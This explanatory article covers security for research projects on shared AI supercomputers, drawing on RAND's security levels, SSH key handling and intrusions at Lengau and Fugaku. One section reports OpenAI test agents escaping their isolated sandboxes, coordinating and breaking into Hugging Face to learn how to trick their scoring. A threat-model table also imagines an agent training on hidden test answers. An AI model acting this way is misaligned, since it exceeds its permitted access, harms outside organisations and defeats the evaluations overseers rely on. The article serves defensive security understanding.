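# Protecting research projects on shared AI computing infrastructure from targeted attacks

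## Shared AI computing and what a research project keeps on it

Shared AI computing infrastructure consists of large computers that one institution runs and many unrelated research projects use at once. It includes national supercomputers, university clusters, rented cloud machines and platforms that offer ready-made AI models. These machines suit AI work because they have many graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that train and run neural networks far faster than ordinary processors by doing thousands of simple calculations in parallel.

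Few research groups can buy enough GPUs for themselves. Well-resourced companies and universities hold most of the computing power and data that current AI research needs. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed to narrow this gap with a shared national resource for American researchers. Sharing also suits research because each group's demand is uneven. A group may want 64 GPUs for four days and then none for a month while it studies the results, and on a shared machine other projects can use those GPUs in the meantime.

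The drawback is that the group shares the machine with strangers. Every person, project or automated agent with a legitimate account on the machine is a *tenant*, and tenants of the same machine are *co-tenants*. The *operator* is the institution, including its staff, that runs the machine and has administrator rights on it. A tenant's secrets and the correctness of its results depend on barriers that the operator maintains and that thousands of co-tenants could try to get past.

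### An example project

In a hypothetical project, a hospital and a university are training a model to read medical scans. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the model is finished, these are called its *weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. At 2 bytes each, they take up 140 GB, which fits on a memory stick. The team trains the model on 2 TB of hospital images, using 64 GPUs on a machine with 4,000 other users.

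The imaging project's hardware can be modeled on RIKYU, the new AI supercomputer of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, which has 400 computers with four GPUs each, 1,600 in all (RIKEN, 2026). RIKEN tells its users that RIKYU went into full production on 14 October 2026 at a price of 300 yen per GPU-hour. The imaging project would occupy 16 of the 400 computers, 4% of the machine, and pay 460,800 yen a day before tax. Its 4,000 co-tenants are also realistic, because Fugaku, RIKEN's older and more general supercomputer, appears to have at least that many users. *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 Fugaku users were among the possible victims of a break-in.

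### The path of a job

A machine like RIKYU is a *cluster*, a group of separate computers, or *nodes*, joined by a fast network so that they work as one. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides a cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. A training job involves all four.

A researcher on the imaging team starts in the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Its central part is the *login node*, the computer through which users enter the cluster and submit jobs. RIKEN's *Login* page describes two ways into RIKYU, a web portal and SSH, which is a protocol for typing commands on a distant computer over an encrypted connection. SSH relies on a pair of keys. The researcher registers the public key with the cluster and keeps the private key on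 a laptop, and the login node admits whoever can prove they hold the private key. Many clusters also have data transfer nodes in this zone, which take in large datasets such as the 2 TB of images.

Hundreds or thousands of people may be using the same cluster, according to Colorado State University's *Accessing and Using an HPC*, so heavy work such as training a model should not run on a login node. It goes through a *scheduler*, the program that decides which job runs on which compute nodes and when. The researcher writes a short script that states how many GPUs the job needs, for how long, and what program to start. RIKYU's scheduler, Slurm, gives the job a number, keeps it waiting until enough GPUs are free, and charges the time to the researcher's project. RIKEN's *Slurm* page gives a limit of four days per job.

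The scheduler runs in the management zone, next to the servers that hold user identities, system settings and the logs of the whole machine. Ordinary users cannot log in there, but they send the scheduler requests all day, and it acts on them with high privileges. Guo and colleagues therefore treat taking over such a program as a way to gain more power over the cluster.

When the job's turn comes, it starts in the computing zone. A *compute node* has the same basic parts as a desktop computer, plus GPUs. Each GPU in RIKYU has 173 GiB of memory, according to RIKEN's *System Overview*, so one could hold the finished 140 GB model. Training uses many more GPUs, partly because it requires several additional numbers for each weight and partly because 64 GPUs process the images faster than one. In the most common arrangement, the GPUs work on different images and combine their corrections to the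 weights after each step. This traffic runs over the *interconnect*, the fast network between nodes. A RIKYU node can send up to 3.2 terabits per second, which is fast enough to send the entire model to another node in about a third of a second.

The images are in the storage zone, on a *parallel file system*, which spreads files over many servers and disks so that hundreds of nodes can read at once. All login and compute nodes on RIKYU share the same storage. Each compute node also has its own fast disks for temporary *scratch* files. A job can copy images there to work faster, but the system deletes scratch files when the job ends, according to RIKEN's *Storage* page.

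Under the four-day limit, a training run that lasts several weeks has to stop and resume, so it must save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights and training state from which it can continue. Because files on scratch are deleted, the checkpoints must go on the file system that all the co-tenants' jobs also use. This matters for security because the team cannot keep its half-trained model off shared storage.

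### How the machine tells its users apart

Software keeps the 4,001 parties on this machine out of each other's files. The system attaches an identity, the *user account*, to every file a person creates and every program they start. Accounts belong to *project groups*. RIKYU gives each user a home area of 50 GB, which only the owner can read, and each group an area of 1 TB, which all members can read and change. The imaging team's 2 TB of scans would not fit in the group area, so its leader would have to raise the group's limit, which RIKEN allows up to 100 TB. Sharing an area is convenient, but it also lets the newest student in the group open the same scans and weights as the professor, which is a weakness.

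The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, enforces these rules. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel of the node it runs on compares the program's user identity with the file's permissions and allows or refuses the request. *Root*, the administrator account, is exempt from these checks and can read and change everything on a computer. Guo and colleagues caution that because the parts of a cluster delegate authority to one another, root on a single compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration. They add that file permissions and the operating system's own checks are often the only boundaries between users.

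AI programs need exact versions of many software libraries, and different projects need different ones. Researchers therefore pack their programs into *containers*, which have their own view of files and processes but share the host's kernel. RIKEN provides a container tool, Apptainer, on RIKYU. A *virtual machine* separates its contents more thoroughly. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program beneath it, the *hypervisor*, divides the real hardware between several virtual machines. The extra layers make virtual machines somewhat slower than containers, according to KISTI's *Singularity 컨테이너*, a user guide to the Korean supercomputer Neuron. Clusters are built for speed, so they mostly use containers, and a flaw in the shared kernel threatens every container on the node.

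### Four kinds of sharing

On a **national supercomputer** such as RIKYU, tenants from many institutions share nearly everything, including login nodes, the scheduler, the interconnect and storage, and they may share compute nodes too. RIKEN told RIKYU's first users that during the early-access period a job could take one of the four GPUs in a node, which left three for other jobs. The imaging project's main job is large enough to fill 16 nodes, so it shares none of them with other tenants if the scheduler assigns it whole nodes. Its small test jobs could still share a node with other tenants' jobs. Some centres let tenants request a whole node. The *Job Execution* page for ABCI, another Japanese AI machine, lists a type of job that gets a node with eight GPUs to itself. Projects accept the remaining sharing because no other machine within their budget is as large. They must first apply for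 access, and national access programmes differ in whom they admit.

A **university cluster** has the same parts on a smaller scale, with a single university as operator and its staff and students as the main tenants. Users often notice the sharing as lost speed. According to Kyushu University's *Resource Groups* page, a job that asks for fewer than eight GPUs may slow down because of other jobs on its node. This also matters for security, because it means that strangers' programs run side by side on one computer. For a fixed yearly rate, Hokkaido University's *Supercomputer service* offers a group exclusive use of processors and GPUs, which gives it some privacy and spares it the wait for other people's jobs. Everyone else shares a common pool, which is usually better value for a group that computes in bursts.

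Customers of a **rented GPU cloud** typically get virtual machines or whole servers from a company. They share the physical hardware, the hypervisor and the provider's management software, but not a login node or a file system unless they set one up. A customer can hold root on its own virtual machines, which brings freedom and a good deal of work. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, has mapped NIST's four zones onto its own services under a *shared responsibility model*, in which the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures what it builds on top. A hospital team that rents 64 GPUs this way is more separated from other customers than it would be at a supercomputing centre, but it has to do much of the work that the centre's staff would have done and may make mistakes in doing it. In return, it gets GPUs at short notice and without a research application.

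On a **hosted model platform**, the operator runs the model, and the tenant sends in questions, documents or its own training data without getting a computer to work on. According to RIKEN, RIKYU includes such a service, RiVault, which lets users reach language models from a web page or from their own programs. Tenants may share the running model, because the server software commonly processes several users' requests together on the same GPUs to save money. The operator's software also normally handles every request in readable form. Projects accept this because the platform spares them from needing GPUs or the skill to run them.

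A project can use more than one of the four kinds. The imaging team might train on a national machine, test its code on the university's cluster and use a hosted model to help write that code, in which case it would have to trust three operators.

### What the project leaves on the machine

A cluster is a workplace as well as a calculator, and months of work pile up on it. For the imaging project on a machine with RIKYU's layout, the pile would look roughly like this:

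| What | Size | Usual place | Who can open it, apart from root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital images | 2 TB | Group area | All project members |
| Weights of the model | 140 GB | Group area | All project members |
| Each full checkpoint | About 980 GB | Group area | All project members |
| Code and containers | A few GB | Group or home area | Members, or the owner alone |
| Logs and unpublished results | Usually small | Group or home area | Members, or the owner alone |
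| Keys to other systems | Under 1 MB | Home area | The owner alone |

The checkpoint is much larger than the model because a common training method stores three extra 4-byte numbers for each parameter, which add 840 GB to the 140 GB of weights. An attacker needs only the weights to use the model, but would also want the other 840 GB to continue training it.

File size is a poor guide to value here. The images are patients' data, and a hospital cannot replace them after a leak the way a bank replaces cards. The weights hold the product of the project's work, data and computing time in one file. The code contains the method, and a small change to it can alter every later result. A rival could use the unpublished results to publish first, and the team needs them to be correct because it will base its conclusions on them.

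Logs are often more sensitive than they look. They record settings, error rates and file names, from which a knowledgeable reader can work out what a project is trying and how well it is going. Some of this is visible without a break-in. Guo and colleagues note that users on shared login nodes can see each other's commands and submitted jobs. File names and dates can reveal sensitive facts even to someone who cannot read the files.

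Research data on a cluster can be destroyed as well as stolen. Clusters often do not back up user data by default, because there is too much of it, and leave users to keep copies elsewhere. A team that keeps its only good checkpoint on the cluster can lose it if an intruder deletes it or a team member mistypes a command.

Private keys are the smallest items in the table, but their theft may do the most damage. Researchers often fetch code and data from other systems, and for convenience they store the private keys for those systems on the cluster. Advice on this is inconsistent. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *storage tutorial* lists SSH keys among the things a home directory is for, whereas Japan's National Institute of Genetics (NIG) tells its users to keep private keys only on their own computers and never on the server. NIG's rule is safer, because anyone with root access to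 the cluster can read any home directory and use any unprotected private key stored there. Many people evidently store keys on clusters anyway. RIKEN found signs that intruders had taken 430 keys to other institutions' systems from Fugaku, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026).

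## What makes an attack targeted, and who might carry one out

A nosy student, a criminal with stolen keys and a foreign intelligence service would each attack the imaging project differently, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing against another. Security engineers therefore start from a *threat model*, a short description of the attack they want to withstand. For a project on a shared machine, it must specify which asset the attacker is after, who the attacker is, what access they start with, and what they aim to do.

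Suppose a rival research group has an ordinary account on the same cluster as the imaging project and wants the project's weights so that it can publish a similar model first. File permissions that keep other tenants out of the project's group area are a sensible defence. If the rival has recruited a member of the project, those permissions won't stop it, because members are allowed to read the weights. If the rival wants the model to fail, the team also has to detect altered files. An operator's assurance that its cluster is "secure" is therefore of little use to the team unless it knows which attacker, asset, access and aim the operator had in mind.

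### Data theft, model theft and interference

*Data theft* is copying a project's information without permission. In the imaging project, a thief could copy the scans, code, logs or unpublished results. *Model theft* is obtaining the trained model without permission, usually by copying the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) of how AI companies could protect their models, also counts mimicry as model theft. A thief who sends a hosted model enough questions can train an imitation on the answers without copying the weights.

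Weights are data too, but model theft deserves its own name because someone who steals the weights can run the model almost at once. A thief who takes the scans and the code still has to pay for the training. Beyond the weights, RAND lists only two requirements, the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which a thief may be able to infer from the weights.

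The largest commercial models get some protection from their size. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls their weights uniquely defensible because files of a terabyte or more are hard to move out of a building unnoticed. At 140 GB, the imaging project has much less of this protection.

*Interference* is changing, corrupting or stopping a project's work. An intruder could mislabel some of the scans, or alter or delete a checkpoint. Theft leaves every file in place and unchanged, so the team may never learn of it unless the system logged the copying. An altered file is easier to catch if the team has kept a *checksum*, a short code computed from the file that changes when the file does. An intruder can also combine theft and interference, for example by copying a checkpoint and then deleting the original to demand a ransom. RAND's study leaves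 out interference, so its security levels, discussed below, cover only some of the threats to a research project.

### Opportunistic attacks and the break-in at Lengau

A *targeted attack* aims at a particular project's data, model or results. An *opportunistic* attacker breaks into whatever machine is vulnerable, usually for something that many machines could provide, such as computing time or passwords.

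The break-in at Lengau, South Africa's flagship supercomputer, looks opportunistic. According to MyBroadband's *South Africa’s flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026), users noticed on 25 May 2026 that the cluster was performing badly. The operator, the Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC), shut down the compute nodes, reinstalled them from clean copies and let users back in. After another attack on 30 May, CHPC disconnected the cluster from the internet. It told users that intruders had installed software to mine cryptocurrency, which means using the cluster's hardware and electricity to run calculations that earn digital money.

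Cryptocurrency mining requires processors but not the research stored on a cluster. MyBroadband used an online calculator to estimate that the 32,832 processor cores in the Lengau cluster's ordinary nodes could earn thousands of rand a day in Monero, a currency designed to be untraceable. The cluster's nine GPU nodes would have added only 51 rand.

In August the science minister, Blade Nzimande, confirmed the presence of the mining software in a written reply to parliament. He blamed the breach on "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*). Lengau dates from 2016, and the original vendors no longer fully support some of its components, which explains why it was vulnerable but not who attacked it.

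It is less clear what else the intruders took. CHPC first told users that their passwords, private keys and stored data were likely compromised. Its parent organisation, the CSIR, later said there was no evidence that research data had been compromised, and The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline* describes the damage as apparently limited to credentials and authentication keys. CHPC's and the CSIR's statements could both be true, since an intruder who can read a file system may be able to copy from it without leaving evidence. Lengau users should have replaced every key, and they could not be sure that their data was safe.

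Lengau's users noticed the first attack because it disrupted their jobs. Someone trying to steal one project's model weights would have had no reason to slow anything down, and CHPC might have taken much longer to find out. The break-in also harmed projects that nobody had singled out. On 2 June, CHPC expected researchers to be without access to their stored files until at least 8 June. Anyone who now holds the stolen keys can also choose a particular project to target later.

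### Who might attack, and what they start with

The most ordinary attacker is a **curious or rival co-tenant**. Login nodes often show users each other's commands and jobs, so a rival could learn when the imaging team trains, and on how many nodes, without breaking a rule. To read the files, the rival needs a flaw in the software that separates users or a mistake by the team, such as a folder left open to everyone. Unskilled people can exploit such mistakes. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to RAND's study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked security experts which routes of attack even the least capable attackers could use. The experts' answers included wrong settings, exposed passwords and keys, former employees, and deceiving people into giving access.

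A **member of the project** already has access to the group area. The motive could be a grudge, money or a wish to take the model to their next job. A member can interfere with the work as easily as steal it, and the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with colleagues' model training. Former members whose accounts are still open have the same access.

An **outsider with a stolen account** gets the owner's rights. If the owner is on the imaging team, the outsider can open the scans. If the owner is a student on an unrelated project, the outsider is in the position of a co-tenant, which is still much better than breaking in from the internet. This is why the keys that intruders apparently took from Fugaku are valuable.

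A **corrupt or coerced administrator** has root access, so file permissions don't stop them. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the organisation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked such human routes as their top concern. They were thinking of research know-how, which people carry in their heads, so their ranking may not hold for large files, although an administrator can copy a large file as easily as a small one.

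A **foreign intelligence service** can acquire any of these positions by stealing an account, recruiting a student, threatening an administrator's relatives or having someone apply for computing time. It can also tamper with hardware before delivery, which few other attackers could manage. IAPS expects states such as China and Russia to target AI data centres, both to steal intellectual property and to sabotage systems that armies and industries depend on. IAPS writes for Western governments, but research centres elsewhere face the same threat from Western agencies. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

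Published cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of known state thefts at academic clusters therefore does not mean there have been none.

### An AI agent as the attacker

The newest kind of attacker is an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. It may have its own account or use a researcher's. In July 2026, such agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores models and datasets for much of the AI research community.

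The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on 898 exercises. Each was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without internet access. They got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall course of events.

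OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents anticipated a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain, and the break-in earned them no points.

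Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models on its platform. It determined that an AI system had carried out the more than 17,000 recorded actions, but not whose system it was. OpenAI identified the system as its own four days after this disclosure, while investigating a break-in by its agents at one of its research clusters.

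This was a targeted attack by the definition above, because the agents were looking for information about one particular evaluation. OpenAI writes that no human directed them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. A threat model limited to people who hold a grudge, are paid to attack or fear prison would have missed these agents.

The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards, asked them to hack, and used a research model it did not plan to release. A co-tenant's coding assistant on an academic cluster is a much milder case. But OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. If an agent works under a researcher's account, the cluster's kernel cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the researcher's.

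### How capable the attacker is

Two attackers with the same starting position may differ widely in skill, money and patience. RAND sorts attacks into five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, by how much effort the attacker puts into a single operation.

| Capacity | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security experience | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
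| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

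RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal groups because defending against either takes about the same investment. A disgruntled employee doesn't have the ten people or million-dollar budget associated with that category.

Each capacity has a matching *security level* that should withstand it, from SL1 for OC1 to SL5 for OC5. RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. It says an SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, but that one could only "plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

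To decide what each security level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. The experts helped to score how feasible each method was for attackers of each capacity, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned defences against each method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it, and adjusted the results after further rounds of expert comment. The levels are therefore based on expert opinion, and nobody has measured how many attacks an SL2 system stops. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, probably because states keep their best methods secret.

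The scheme is still in use. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept its capacities and the general definitions of its levels, and applied them to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They counted 44 ways to steal such insights. Other recent work concerns the highest level, SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group working on a standard for SL5, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it in the United States.

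Nevo, who also worked on both RAND studies, expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, which is a problem for a scale based on people and months. OpenAI's 700 agents would fall between OC4 and OC5 by headcount, but they did their work in days and nobody had hired them. One person with capable agents may soon be able to mount an operation that took ten professionals in 2024.

### The level an academic cluster can claim

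SL1 consists of ordinary good practice. RAND's list includes regular software updates, logs of who opened what, users with no more rights than they need, and *multifactor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password or key. A well-run academic cluster can do all this and could plausibly qualify for SL1. Lengau, with components that their makers no longer fully support, would have had trouble meeting even SL1.

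SL2 is harder to meet. Among other things, the organisation must log every sensitive use of the weights, keep track of all copies on its network, commission outside security reviews and have qualified staff available at all times. A well-funded national centre could manage the reviews and the staff. Tracking the copies is difficult because they belong to the tenants, who make and move them as they please, and the operator often does not know which files are weights.

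At SL3, authorised users can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the weights must be stored on dedicated machines. Both rules conflict with how researchers use a cluster, where any member of a group can open a checkpoint as a file on shared storage. An ordinary academic cluster would have to be fundamentally redesigned to reach SL3.

So a cluster can plausibly claim SL1 and parts of SL2, but even this somewhat overstates its security. RAND had AI companies in mind, whose attackers are either outsiders or insiders. In defining OC1 and OC2, it assumes that the attacker has no prior access to the organisation, and it warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level. But every co-tenant on a cluster already has an account and is allowed to run programs there. A cluster that meets SL1 may therefore be less secure against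 a hobbyist with an account than the rating suggests.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose an intelligence service has one of its agents apply for computing time with a real research project, and the application succeeds on merit. As long as the agent only runs that project, nobody's data, model or results are under attack, even if the research is useful to an army. The operator may not want such a tenant, but that is a matter for its admissions process. The attack begins when the agent tries to get at another project's files.

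Before that, the agent may spend a long time studying job names and user lists that the cluster shows to everyone. Its purpose is already hostile, but its behaviour is the same as a curious student's and breaks no rule. An operator cannot see purposes, so it has to rely on who the applicant is and what the account does.

A thief who copies every key on a machine and sorts them later is also hard to classify. The copying is opportunistic, since the thief does not care whose keys they are. The attack becomes targeted when someone picks out the imaging team's key and uses it to fetch the scans. This could happen months later, and that person may have bought the key from the thief.

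The same would apply to stolen files. SlashGear's *Alleged Supercomputer Hack Could Be The Biggest Breach In China's History* relays a CNN report that a hacker took more than 10 petabytes from a Chinese supercomputer, 5,000 times the size of the imaging project's dataset. The machine is believed to be at the national centre in Tianjin, which has an estimated 6,000 or more clients. According to Security Magazine, the alleged hacker asks thousands of dollars for a limited preview and hundreds of thousands for everything. The theft is unconfirmed, but the offer makes commercial sense, since a thief with files from thousands of clients does not need to know which ones matter because the buyers will know. An opportunistic theft from a shared machine may therefore be the first stage of a targeted attack on a project that uses it.

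The third case is an honest user whose account someone else uses. Suppose a doctoral student lends a friend her password. If he only wants to run a job of his own, she has broken a rule, but no project is under attack. If he copies the imaging project's weights, he is the attacker, even though he used her account. The logs show her name in both cases, as they would if a stranger had stolen the password or her AI agent had searched for the weights on its own. An operator who sees suspicious activity on an account should therefore lock it at once but be slow to accuse its owner.

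### A threat model for the imaging project

A project has several threat models, one for each attack that it takes seriously. For the imaging team, a first list could look like this:

| Asset | Attacker | Starts with | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rival research group | Its own account on the cluster | Publish or sell a similar model |
| All scans | Criminal | A team member's stolen account | Blackmail the hospital |
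| Results | Resentful team member | Full access to the group area | Make the model fail |
| Hidden test answers | The team's own AI agent | The account of the researcher who runs it | Raise the model's score |
| A few patients' scans | Foreign intelligence service | A coerced administrator | Learn about an official's health |

The rival may need no more than OC1 or OC2 skills, because having the account avoids much of the work of breaking in. The criminal could be OC2 or OC3, depending on how hard the account was to steal. The resentful member counts as OC3 under RAND's rule, yet needs only the ability to edit a file. Unlike the others, the AI agent might ruin the study while trying to help. If it trains the model on the test answers, the score rises but no longer measures how well the model reads new scans.

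Only the intelligence service is clearly in OC4 or above, and a rough calculation suggests it would have little reason to steal a model just to save the cost of training one. At RIKYU's prices, 30 days of training on 64 GPUs cost about 13.8 million yen, or $92,000 at 150 yen to the dollar. A state would waste money if it spent anything near OC4's $10 million to avoid that cost. RAND points out that such a state already has the tools and staff, so one more operation costs it far less than $10 million. Even so, it could probably train a similar model itself more easily.

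The scans are different, because an attacker cannot use computing power to reproduce an official's medical history. If the hospital treats ministers or generals, their scans could attract an attacker whom an academic cluster cannot stop. The team can train its model on 2 TB of images without those few patients, so the simplest precaution is to remove their scans before the dataset goes to the cluster.

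## Stolen accounts and the spread of intruders between computing centres

The criminal in the imaging team's threat model starts with a team member's stolen account. To use it, the criminal has to pass *authentication*, which checks that a person trying to use an account holds a secret or device belonging to it. A criminal who has stolen the secret or device can pass, because authentication does not show that the person holding it is its owner.

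### How an SSH key pair works

The main weakness of a password is that the user sends it to the cluster at every login, so an intruder who controls the login node can record it. With an SSH key pair, the private key can stay on the user's laptop.

In Ed25519, a common type of key pair, the private key amounts to a secret number *a* of about 250 bits. The public key is *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve and *aB* means adding *B* to itself *a* times using the curve's addition rule. A laptop computes *A* from *a* in a fraction of a millisecond. Computing *a* from *A* would take an ordinary computer about 2<sup>126</sup> steps with the best publicly known methods, which no existing machine could finish. The owner can therefore give *A* to anyone.

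When a researcher on the imaging team logs in to RIKYU, the two computers go through these steps:

1. The laptop and the login node set up an encrypted connection and both compute a session identifier, a number unique to that connection.
2. The laptop uses the private key to compute a signature over the session identifier and the account name.
3. The login node looks up the public keys registered for that account and checks the signature against them.

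Each connection has a different identifier, so a signature recorded from one connection cannot be reused for another. Even an intruder in full control of the login node cannot work out the private key from what the laptop sends.

This protection depends on where the private key is stored. Suppose a researcher's jobs on RIKYU need code from her university's cluster. The jobs may start at three in the morning, when she isn't there to type a password, so she puts a private key in her home directory on RIKYU and registers the matching public key at the university. Anyone who has root on RIKYU or gets into her account there can then read the private key and use it to log in to her university account. An intruder can usually find out easily which servers to try, because SSH keeps a list of the servers it has connected to in the same directory. The university cannot tell the thief's signature from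 hers, and RIKYU's operator cannot cancel the key, because only the university can remove the public key from its list of accepted keys.

She can protect the file with a *passphrase*, from which SSH derives another key to encrypt it. Without a passphrase, a thief who has the file can use the key immediately. If there is one, the thief has to guess it first, but can do so on their own computers, where no login node counts the failures. At a million guesses a second, a thief could try all of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight random lower-case letters in less than two and a half days. Trying every combination of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 would take about seven billion years.

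### Lateral movement

In *lateral movement*, an intruder uses access to one system to reach others. This can happen inside a cluster, for instance from a web server to the management servers, or between institutions. The University of Tokyo disclosed a case of the second kind in March 2026. According to Botcrawl's *University of Tokyo Data Breach Confirmed After Attackers Use Stolen Researcher Credentials*, attackers had entered a laboratory's research server with an outside collaborator's stolen credentials.

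Supercomputing centres are especially exposed to intruders spreading between them because they share many users. Fugaku belongs to HPCI, a Japanese national programme that also includes supercomputers at 14 research institutions (浅見, 2025, *「富岳」とHPCIの利用について*). The institutions also run a joint *single sign-on*, according to an annual report on Kyushu University's computing services (九州大学, 2024). Single sign-on lets a user log in once and then enter several systems. The centres can block a stolen account in one place, but until they do, the thief can enter several systems too.

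### The intrusion at Fugaku and RIKYU

On 10 November 2026 an intruder got into Fugaku's operating systems through a public web dashboard that showed how busy the supercomputer was. The intruder then reached the internal network that staff use to run the machine and took control of several servers. RIKEN later found that the intruder had planted or changed scripts on some of them.

RIKEN pays an outside company to maintain these systems. That company noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, as Jiji Press reported in *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026). The Japanese news site behind 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026) took the times of what followed from RIKEN's first report:

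| November 2026 | What RIKEN did |
|---|---|
| 13th, 16:33 | Confirmed the intrusion |
| 13th, 20:59 | Told the education and science ministry |
| 13th, 22:07 | Isolated the system that the intruder had come through |
| 14th, 04:30 | Shut Fugaku to users and blocked outside access |
| 14th, 20:20 | Replaced the administrative keys |
| 15th, 10:51 | Told the other HPCI institutions |
| 15th, 16:18 | Emailed users, stopped all jobs and disabled every user's login key |
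| 16th, 17:55 | Told the data protection authority |

The science minister said on 17 November that RIKEN had learned on the 14th that someone had taken a key giving administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku (日本時事新聞, *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件*, 2026). Users learned of the intrusion by email two days after RIKEN had confirmed it. Posts about the emails appeared on X the same day, before RIKEN had made a public statement (钱, *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问*, Xinhua, 2026).

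The intruder reached the records of 4,222 Fugaku users. RIKEN first said the exposed data included names, email addresses and user IDs. After rechecking the logs with the help of AI, it added postal addresses, employers, telephone numbers and the type of identity document each person had used. It has found no sign that copies of the documents leaked. The names and email addresses of up to 375 RIKYU users may also have leaked, because RIKEN kept them in the same authentication system. If the imaging project had been on RIKYU, its members could have been among those users.

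The intruder also went through some users' home directories and collected 430 private keys and similar credentials for systems elsewhere. Of these, 233 had no passphrase. RIKEN found that the intruder had used some of the 430 to try to connect to other systems. RIKEN is treating all of them as leaked and has asked the owners to cancel them on every system that accepts them.

On the day the incident became public, Kyoto University decided to introduce multifactor authentication so that nobody could enter its supercomputer with only a key from Fugaku. This account comes from 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia.

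RIKEN has changed its explanation of the break-in. Its first report put repairing "the exploited software vulnerability" at the top of its list of remedies. On 3 December it told a committee of the ministry that the intruder had exploited a combination of individual settings, not a software flaw, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). Installing the latest updates would not have kept the intruder out. RIKEN had ordered an update to Fugaku's security-related systems in April, according to JETRO's *Notice on the use of single tendering procedures* (2026).

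Settings that are harmless separately can create a weakness together. Suppose one setting lets the dashboard's server fetch figures from the internal network, and another lets an internal program accept any request from that server, because only staff were supposed to control it. An engineer who reviews either setting alone might approve it. The Japanese government's cybersecurity office had warned of something similar on 5 November, five days before the break-in. It wrote that attackers were searching public websites on a large scale, probably with AI, and urged organisations to expose as little as possible.

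Fugaku was still closed in early December. RIKEN will decide when to reopen it after separating public services from the management network, rebuilding the affected servers, redesigning the network and adding security tools that use AI. It is also setting up an investigation committee with outside experts and revising how it divides emergency work with its contractor. Money may be a harder problem. Running Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen this financial year, including about 13 billion for electricity, utilities and other operating costs. RIKEN told Nikkei Asia that it spends little on security by comparison.

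### What is still unknown

RIKEN describes the attacker only as an outside third party. It has not publicly blamed a state, a criminal group or an AI agent, and the known facts fit all three. The intruder collected keys, which suggests that they wanted to get into other institutions. Both a spy after one particular project and a criminal who sells access would want that.

It is also uncertain whether research data left the machine. RIKEN lists users' research files as possibly affected, but it has confirmed "no concrete facts" showing that research results leaked. As at Lengau, this is weak reassurance, because the intruder was inside for up to four days and someone had taken a key with administrator rights. A project that had unpublished results on Fugaku should assume that a stranger could have read them. It should also compare its files with copies from before 10 November, since the intruder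 altered scripts on some servers and could have altered other things.

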